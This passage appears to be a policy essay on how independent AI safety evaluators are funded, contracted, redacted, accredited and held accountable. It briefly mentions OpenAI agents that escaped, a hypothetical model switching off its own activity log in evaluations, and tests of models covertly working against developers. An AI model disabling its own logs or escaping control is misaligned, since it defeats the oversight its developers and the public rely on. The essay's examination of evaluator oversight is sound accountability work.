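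Bass's theory is also hard to test, because almost any report METR published would fit one half of it. He argues that METR can't risk harming Anthropic, which suggests that METR will play down danger. But he also argues that alarm about AI helps Anthropic by creating hype and demand for regulation, which suggests that METR will exaggerate danger.

METR replied that it takes no money from the leading AI companies. That answers the claim about the payroll, but not the question about donors who own shares in those companies. METR could address this by publishing how much each large donor gives and asking those donors to declare their stakes.

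### Marriages and job moves

Some personal ties are better documented than the financial ones. Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators of OpenAI's escaped agents is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, and became a separate organisation in 2023. Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the foundation Coefficient Giving.

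Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, looked for such ties across the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that had published a letter asking companies to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. He found the same people at several of them. Rajiv Dattani, for example, is a board member and former chief operating officer of METR and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs the member organisation Guidelight, had worked at OpenAI and at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR.

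Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" paid for scrutiny of BP and Shell. Most would probably laugh. He also compares the evaluators to a foundation funded by the tobacco company Philip Morris. But an investor who gives away shares has less control over an evaluator than a company that pays it directly, and may have less desire to protect the company.

The overlap among evaluators is a problem even if nobody is corrupt. People who have worked for the same few organisations may share the same blind spots and hesitate to criticise a friend's report. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at the leading companies are well suited to evaluating their models. They are probably right about the skills. A rule that excluded everyone who had worked at an AI company would leave evaluators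 who understood the models much less well.

A narrower rule would bar people from evaluating a company they had recently left, or in which they or their spouse held shares or a senior post. Evaluators could also ask staff to report job talks with a company as soon as the talks begin, since the evaluation may be over by the time someone changes jobs.

### What a reasonable outsider would think

METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, includes a test for whether a tie matters. Staff are to write down every potential conflict among the people working on a risk assessment and what each person contributed. They then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read all of it would trust the assessment materially less.

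METR's test is a good one because its imagined outsider knows everything relevant, and so would know that Bass's chain has a missing link. Bak-Coleman puts more weight on whether the public perceives an evaluator as independent. By that standard, anyone could destroy an evaluator's independence by spreading a rumour that became popular.

METR wrote the test for conflicts among staff, but it also works for funding. On the public evidence, the chain Bass alleged shouldn't reduce a reasonable person's trust in METR very much. That would change if METR disclosed that, say, half its budget came from a foundation with most of its wealth in Anthropic. An organisation with one dominant donor, such as Epoch AI, should state that donor's holdings prominently in any report on Anthropic.

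The marriage is a harder case. If Christiano and OpenAI began discussing the board seat only after the investigation, an outsider has little reason to doubt the findings. If they discussed it while his wife was investigating the company, many reasonable people would trust the report less, even if she did everything properly. To settle this, an outsider would need to know when the discussions began, not just when he joined.

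The free tokens probably pass the test for a single report, since an evaluator has to use a model to evaluate it. Free use for unrelated research is more like a gift. METR could make the arrangement easier to judge by publishing what the tokens would have cost.

A remaining weakness is that METR applies the test to itself. People are poor judges of how their own friendships look to strangers, and an evaluator short of experts has a reason to decide that a conflict is immaterial. METR could ask outsiders by giving two random groups of readers the same report, describing the conflicts to only one group, and comparing how much each group trusted it.

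### The need for access

Access to companies is harder to give up than money. Of the 14 items from 2026 on METR's *Updates* page by early November, eight reported METR's assessments of particular companies' models, risk reports or monitoring systems, six about Anthropic and two about OpenAI. METR could replace a lost donor with another, but if Anthropic stopped cooperating, no other company could give METR access to Anthropic's models and records.

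Short agreements add to the pressure. Protos reported that Anthropic's September agreement with METR was for eight weeks, so renewal would come up soon after the evaluators started work. A later agreement with Anthropic lets METR publish without prior approval, but that right doesn't guarantee METR the access it needs for its next report.

Some assessments need several companies to cooperate. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, a pilot study with participation from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, assessed the risk that AI agents working inside such companies could go rogue. In any joint study, the terms on which a company may withdraw affect what readers learn. Suppose ten companies take part, four have a serious problem, and two of those four withdraw after seeing their results. If the evaluator doesn't mention the withdrawals, readers will see the problem at two of eight companies (25%)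 instead of four of ten (40%).

Every sentence in such a report could be true, as with the dropped finding. An evaluator can prevent the distortion by naming the participants before the work begins. If companies refuse to join on those terms, the evaluator can at least publish how many withdrew and at what stage. This might deter some cautious companies from taking part, but readers would know they were missing.

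METR publishes criticism of companies it depends on. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. Such criticism is good evidence that access has not silenced METR, though it can't show whether METR has ever left something out.

### An experiment on who chooses the auditor

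The best evidence that an auditor's incentives affect its findings comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Industrial plants in the state had to commission pollution audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

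Working with the state's pollution regulator, the economists studied 473 plants for two years. About half kept the usual system. For the others, the economists assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended partly on accuracy.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when in fact 59% did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because they could no longer count on a favorable report.

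The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the fees or the repeat measurements. Measuring chimney smoke twice is also easier than establishing whether an AI agent is safe. A second team could repeat an evaluator's tests and still miss the same danger.

Even so, the old Gujarat system is uncomfortably close to the one the White House accord's signatories are building, in which AI companies hire their own auditors. An independent body could instead collect a fee from each company and assign it a qualified evaluator. With so few experienced evaluators, the assignment could not be very random, and the same group might often return to the same company, but the company would no longer decide which group returned. The body would also need the power to make companies admit their assigned evaluators. Otherwise, a company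 could still choose its evaluator by obstructing the ones it disliked.

### The dropped finding

In the invented case, the director removed a finding because the company hinted about next year's access. The finding was that a model switched off its own activity log in 3 of 100 trials. At that rate, an agent performing 1,000 tasks a day would switch off its log about 30 times a day, so readers had good reason to want the result.

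METR's ban on company money would not have prevented the omission, because the company threatened to withdraw access. Apollo's rules would not have prevented it either. The fee didn't depend on the result, and the director may own no shares in the company. Apollo also refuses work that would misrepresent its results. That rule plainly covers the omission, but the director would have to enforce it.

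Suppose a year's access is worth $1 million to the evaluator, and publishing the finding raises the chance of losing it by 30 percentage points. The expected cost of publishing is then $300,000, compared with the earlier estimate of $60,000 for the expected reputational cost of silence. If the company also paid the evaluator fees that netted $500,000 a year, and would end the fees and the access together, the expected cost of publishing would rise to $450,000. Refusing company money therefore cuts that cost by only a third in this example.

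An evaluator with no fees at stake would be better off being honest only if publication raised its chance of losing access by less than 6 percentage points. Granting access for several years, and letting the company end it only for a serious breach such as a leak, might keep the increase that small. So might having a body assign evaluators without asking the company which ones it preferred.

The evaluator could also separate the people who write reports from those who negotiate access. If the researchers had had the final say on findings, the director who received the company's hint would have had to persuade them to drop the result. The researchers would still have known that their jobs depended on access, but any one of them could have refused.

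The result of METR's outsider test is clear in this case, since anyone who learned about the hint and the deletion would trust the report much less. The director could have applied the test in a minute. Readers would have learned nothing about the missing result from a general note that the evaluator relied on the company for access.

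## Accountability through codes, contracts and licences

The director could remove the finding about the activity log because nobody outside the evaluator was entitled to see the original results. Supporters of the institutional theory want to create that entitlement before anything goes wrong. This requires written rules that the watchdog has accepted, someone whose job is to check compliance, and a benefit that the checker can take away. The benefit might be a director's job, a place in an association, access to a company's models, or permission to sell audits.

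A checker who reads the records every year can find misconduct before it hurts anyone, whereas reputation usually works only after a scandal. But somebody has to pay the checker, and a watchdog that doesn't need what a code, contract or licence offers can ignore its rules.

### Boards

A nonprofit's board can see any record and dismiss the director the same day, but its members are usually part-time and learn most of what they know from the director. The board may also be unable to enforce a dismissal. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The board of a small evaluator built around one well-known researcher could also have to reverse a dismissal if the donors sided with the researcher.

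A board can improve its chances by getting information from someone other than the director. For example, it could ask the research staff for a list of every finding cut between a report's first draft and its published version. The list would take an hour to compile, and the director in the invented case would have had to explain the missing result.

### Codes as clubs

Mary Kay Gugerty and Aseem Prakash's *Voluntary Regulation of NGOs and Nonprofits* (2010) compares voluntary codes to clubs. Donors can't easily see whether a nonprofit is well run, so well-run nonprofits can form a club with demanding rules, which makes membership a label donors trust. The club has to attract enough members for people to recognise the label and stop members from using it while ignoring the rules.

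The second problem is that a watchdog can have a financial reason to join a club but none to follow its rules. Suppose compliance costs a watchdog $100,000 a year and the label brings in $300,000. Joining is worthwhile, but a member that ignores the rules saves $100,000 and risks losing $300,000, so it has a financial reason to comply only if the chance of being caught and expelled is above one third. A club that never inspects its members will attract many of them until donors notice and the label becomes worthless, even to members that comply.

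In 2006 Greenpeace, Oxfam, Amnesty International and eight other international NGOs signed an accountability charter, since renamed Accountable Now. Members report on how they follow it, and an independent panel reviews the reports. Critics can quote these reports, but the members write them themselves, so the panel is more likely to notice a missing complaints procedure than a published figure that nobody checked.

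The closest AI equivalent is the AI Evaluator Forum, the group of twelve organisations that publishes the AEF-1 standard. AEF-1 is useful even without inspections, because outsiders can use it to assess an evaluator's working conditions, such as the short time SecureBio had with OpenAI's model.

In September 2026, evaluators also published a letter setting out their minimum conditions for working with AI companies, Reuters reported. The letter calls for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks.

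These demands bind the companies, but they could also make evaluators more honest. A single evaluator that insists on a right to publish may lose the job to a competitor, but if every experienced evaluator insists, the company has to agree or do without them. Companies can still hire somebody else, however, such as a large consultancy that never signed.

To discipline its own members, the forum would need to inspect their work and be willing to expel one. That would be awkward in a group of twelve whose staff have worked for one another. The forum could more easily let outsiders investigate and agree in advance to publish their findings.

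### Contracts with AI companies

Companies have a much quicker sanction, since they can end an evaluator's access and sue for breach of contract. Until recently, some contracts also gave them a veto over publication. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces contract excerpts that required testers to get written approval before publishing. In one, "confidential information" included the tester's own work and the terms of the agreement. OpenAI said it reviewed reports for confidentiality and accuracy, and METR and Apollo published work after such a review. But readers could not tell what OpenAI had refused to approve.

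Amodei promised in September 2026 that embedded evaluators would be free of editorial control. On 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication, according to Reuters' sources. Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

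Anthropic published its terms a week later. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company uses evaluators because it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators therefore see this confidential material and publish their reasoned conclusions. They need expertise, independence (which rules out holding shares in the company), enough access and the freedom to publish, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported.

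An evaluator's freedom to publish can depend on its agreement with the developer. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access for Anthropic's outside evaluators. In the first, evaluators do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. In the second, they see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. The third adds access close to an employee's, and only METR has it. OpenAI's agreements, announced in November, vary by evaluator.

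| Evaluator | Task | Control over publication | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review one chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve | Narrow scope, which Anthropic may widen later |
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and company practices | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in set categories | No customer data or legally privileged material, and by default no model architecture |
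| Apollo at OpenAI | Test whether models could covertly work against their developers | OpenAI can request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Review OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI can request redactions | No published results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

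Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's conditions. The pilot lasts six weeks and Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for more access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and it will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

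In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, although such checks were a main purpose of embedded evaluation. A researcher told Boise State Public Radio that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages either. Mother Jones argues in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that a truly independent investigation would not leave so much of its scope to OpenAI. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. OpenAI answers that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

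### What redactions do to accountability

Even without a veto, a company can remove much of the evidence in a report. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR began before the embedding arrangement, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had studied about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed employees. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

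METR could still state its main conclusions and tell readers that Anthropic had cut the evidence. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It could also disagree with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR accepted that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

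Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by arguing that publishing what drives the speedup could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

I think McCandlish's argument is sound for some of the evidence, but the redactions protect METR, as well as Anthropic, from scrutiny. If METR misread the data, hardly anyone outside the company could prove it. A second evaluator with the same access could check the main conclusions against the full evidence and publish a single sentence on whether the evidence supports them, without revealing any secrets.

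Companies can also influence a report without redacting anything. Reuters reported that after METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's escaped agents, they changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that, apart from the redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also said they had weighed the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. The director in the dropped-finding case felt a similar pressure, though METR and Redwood told their readers about it.

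### Whom the contracts make evaluators answer to

A simple test is to look at who could enforce each promise. If an evaluator reveals a secret, the company can remove the evaluator and sue. The terms that protect readers are mostly permissions. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted its report. Transluce can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions, and Apollo can explain what it could not establish because a confirmation was refused. An evaluator that disclosed none of this might break its own policy, but the company would have no reason to complain.

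The contracts therefore make evaluators accountable to the company for keeping its information confidential, but leave how candid they are with the public to their own principles. Transluce's agreement adds some accountability, because the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the unredacted findings. The committee oversees OpenAI independently of its management and could question Transluce about a weak report. However, it is part of the organisation that controls OpenAI, and the public can't attend those discussions.

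The companies and evaluators could fix much of this by turning the permissions into duties, and the companies would not lose anything they have said they want to keep. A contract could require the evaluator to disclose every important redaction and refused request, and name an outside body that may enforce the requirement. American contract law allows two parties to give a third party that right.

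### Accreditation

An outside body of that kind could also accredit evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" whose standards would need government approval and which could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Its model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The PCAOB inspects the files of firms that audit listed companies, and can fine a firm or bar it from auditing them. David Manheim and colleagues argued in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) that AI needs a standing board because any fixed set of audit standards would soon be out of date.

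Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to observe a cooling-off period when moving between auditing and industry. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Several of the paper's many authors work at METR, Apollo, Transluce and Fathom, which have a stake in any such system, although the paper notes that authorship doesn't imply agreement with every claim.

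The paper also defines four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The first level is the best that current practice achieves, and its auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. The second requires more access and a broader look at the company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level. The paper recommends the first level for advanced developers generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

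A level on the front page of the water-treatment report would have helped the water company judge what the evaluator had looked at, but the company still would not have known that the evaluator skipped a third of its tests. To find skipped tests, the accreditor has to open the evaluator's files, as PCAOB inspectors do, and compare the test plan with the tests the evaluator ran.

Accreditation also needs funding. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, and acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture, though it says pooled or government funding would be better. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments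 of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund convened by the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body.

A pooled fund would stop a single company from rewarding a lenient evaluator. But if an industry body held the fund, the companies could still agree to withhold money from a strict one. An accreditor would be a better choice to hold it, and could also assign the evaluators, as in Gujarat.

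### Licences

An evaluator can ignore an accreditor if companies will hire evaluators without accreditation. A licensing body has more power over auditors where the law requires developers to use licensed ones, because an auditor that loses its licence loses those customers.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, proposed "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from government-licensed private regulators. Dean Ball argued for a version he called "private governance", and Fathom turned this into model legislation for independent verification organisations (IVOs). The argument for IVOs is that agencies understand AI less well than developers do and write rules too slowly, while competing private bodies could keep their standards up to date. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay published by AI Frontiers and the Institute for Law and AI, sets out this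 history and compares the bills.

| Law or bill | Status | Who approves the IVO or sets its standing | Effect on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Introduced in the House in July 2026 | Only licensed IVOs qualify, and they report to federal overseers | The largest must hire one |
| Connecticut's pilot | Enacted in spring 2026 | The state's consumer-protection department, for up to five IVOs | Certification helps them in court but is not a complete defence |
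| SB 813 (California) | Failed | The attorney general would have accredited the private body | Meeting its standards would have shielded them from tort liability |

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

The AI Frontiers essay objects that under the IVO proposals, developers would typically choose and pay the organisation that certifies them. An IVO that fails many systems would lose customers to one that fails few, so competition would lower standards instead of improving them as intended.

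Letting developers choose their IVO causes problems even if every IVO is honest. Suppose Connecticut approves five, and each has a 10% chance of mistakenly passing a certain flawed system. A developer that must accept the first verdict has a 10% chance of getting a certificate. If it can go to another IVO after each failure and keep the failures secret, and the IVOs make their mistakes independently, its chance rises to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A public register of every engagement, including those that ended without a certificate, would remove most of this advantage, as would letting the licensing authority pick the IVO.

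A certificate that shields a developer from lawsuits makes a bad audit more harmful. Under a law like SB 813, the residents who drank the water could have lost their claim against the developer because an evaluator had wrongly cleared the developer. Their claim against the evaluator was already doubtful. Connecticut's approach is safer because a court can still find for the victims.

A licence also holds an IVO accountable only if an authority can revoke it on clear grounds. Good grounds would include skipping planned tests without saying so, hiding a conflict of interest and withholding records from an inspector. Honest mistakes should not be grounds, because an IVO that feared losing its licence over every miss would be reluctant to certify anything. The authority should also have smaller penalties available, because it will hesitate to close an IVO if the state has approved only two or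 three and developers must use one.

### Insurance as an alternative

The AI Frontiers essay proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own capital on their assessments. Suppose a policy covers $1 billion of harm from a system. To break even, the insurer needs an annual premium of at least $10 million if the annual chance of such a loss is 1%, and $30 million if it is 3%. An insurer that accepts a flattering evaluation and charges $10 million for the riskier system loses $20 million a year on average. Insurers therefore have good reason to hire evaluators who find problems and drop those who don't.

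This answers the objection about payment, because evaluators would work for insurers, who want accurate findings and can compare them with later claims. The water company's supplier would have had to satisfy an insurer before installing anything, and the insurer would have asked for the missing tests.

An insurer cares about the losses it has to cover, so it has little interest in harm above the policy's limit. The worst accidents that people fear from AI would bankrupt any insurer, and it may learn nothing about them from past claims because they have never happened. It also has no reason to publish what its evaluators find. For example, if a model switches off its activity log without causing a loss, the insurer might raise the premium without telling the public why.

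Insurance may also be hard to get. Brundage and colleagues want governments to quickly settle insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies. Making insurance compulsory would in effect let insurers decide who may build advanced AI, and if none would sell a policy, the requirement would amount to a ban. Compulsory insurance seems best suited to ordinary, measurable accidents, alongside public audits for other risks.

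### Who supervises the supervisor?

Each of these arrangements adds a supervisor, and a sceptic can ask who will supervise it. The argument runs as follows.

1. Anyone with power over others needs somebody to hold them accountable.
2. That somebody has power too, and so needs a supervisor as well.
3. The chain of supervisors has to stop somewhere.

The last supervisor is then accountable to nobody, and everyone below depends on an authority that nobody checks.

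Supervisors can check each other in a loop with nobody at the top, although the third premise assumes they must form a chain. An accreditor inspects evaluators, a legislature can replace the accreditor's board, and voters can replace the legislators. Evaluators and reporters can publish evidence that the accreditor favours one company, which voters and legislators can then act on.

Courts already work roughly this way, and few people think the regress argument means that courts can't hold anyone accountable. The argument does show that adding another supervisor achieves little if that supervisor is no more answerable than the last.

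Loops can also fail, usually because the people in them share an interest or a blind spot. Suppose three checkers each miss a bad report half the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it one time in eight. If they trained together and overlook the same things, all three miss it nearly half the time, so the second and third checkers add little. AI evaluation is closer to the second case than it should be, because many evaluators have worked at the same few organisations.

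Former PCAOB employees who had moved to KPMG, one of the firms the PCAOB inspects, helped the firm find out which audits the inspectors planned to examine, and KPMG staff improved those files in advance. Although the inspections had been compromised, a separate authority, the Securities and Exchange Commission, could still punish the firm, and KPMG paid it a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI accreditor would need similar protection, especially a cooling-off period for its inspectors and somebody outside the field who can investigate it.

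### How each case would turn out

The leak is the easiest case for contracts to handle. The evaluator who passed a model's design to a friend broke a rule that everyone accepts, and the developer can expel both the evaluator and the organisation. METR's embedded team at Anthropic works under binding agreements, and even METR's other researchers who work with Anthropic can't see the team's work, according to Clubic. That limits how many people could leak. Reuters reported that companies had also discussed having employees watch embedded teams as they work. This might prevent some leaks, but it would also discourage staff from telling evaluators anything unwelcome. An accreditor could do better by suspending the individual, who would otherwise be free to join another evaluator.

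Inspections would help most with the false reassurance. If an accreditor checks one report in five, an evaluator that skips tests on a single report has a 20% chance of getting caught, rising to 89% if it skips tests on ten. If getting caught means losing accreditation worth $5 million, skipping tests on even one report carries an expected penalty of $1 million. An inspector might also find the gap during the two months before anyone in the town falls ill, while a lawsuit or newspaper investigation is unlikely to uncover it that early.

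Catching the dropped finding requires a further rule, because an inspector who reads only the published report will see nothing wrong. Evaluators could deposit their complete results with the accreditor before the company sees a draft, as medical researchers register trials before they know the outcome. If inspections raised the chance of discovery from 0.02 to 0.2, the director's expected reputational loss from silence would rise from $60,000 to $600,000, well above the $300,000 expected cost of publishing. This assumes the evaluator is free to publish. If the developer used the model only internally, terms like Transluce's would still keep the result from the public, and only the board committee would see it.

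If a code required advocates to disclose funders with a stake in their work, an advocate hiding such a funder would not join. Legislators have more leverage because they can refuse to hear advocates who don't disclose. Committees of the US House of Representatives already require outside witnesses to disclose certain government grants and foreign-government payments. A state legislature could also require disclosure of large funders with a stake in the bill, and apply the rule to anyone who submits a draft as well as to those who testify. An advocate could still lie, but it would be much easier to punish for signing a false statement than for not mentioning a funder.

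Codes, contracts and licences can do little about the false alarm. The four-person monitor has no access to lose and needs no accreditation. Requiring it to get a licence would mean that critics of AI companies needed the government's permission to publish. American courts would almost certainly forbid that, and it would be a bad idea anywhere. The remaining checks are the monitor's own board and whatever code it chooses to adopt. Greenpeace voluntarily wrote its rule about two independent laboratories after the Brent Spar mistake. A monitor could similarly require a second person to confirm where a leaked document came from before publication.
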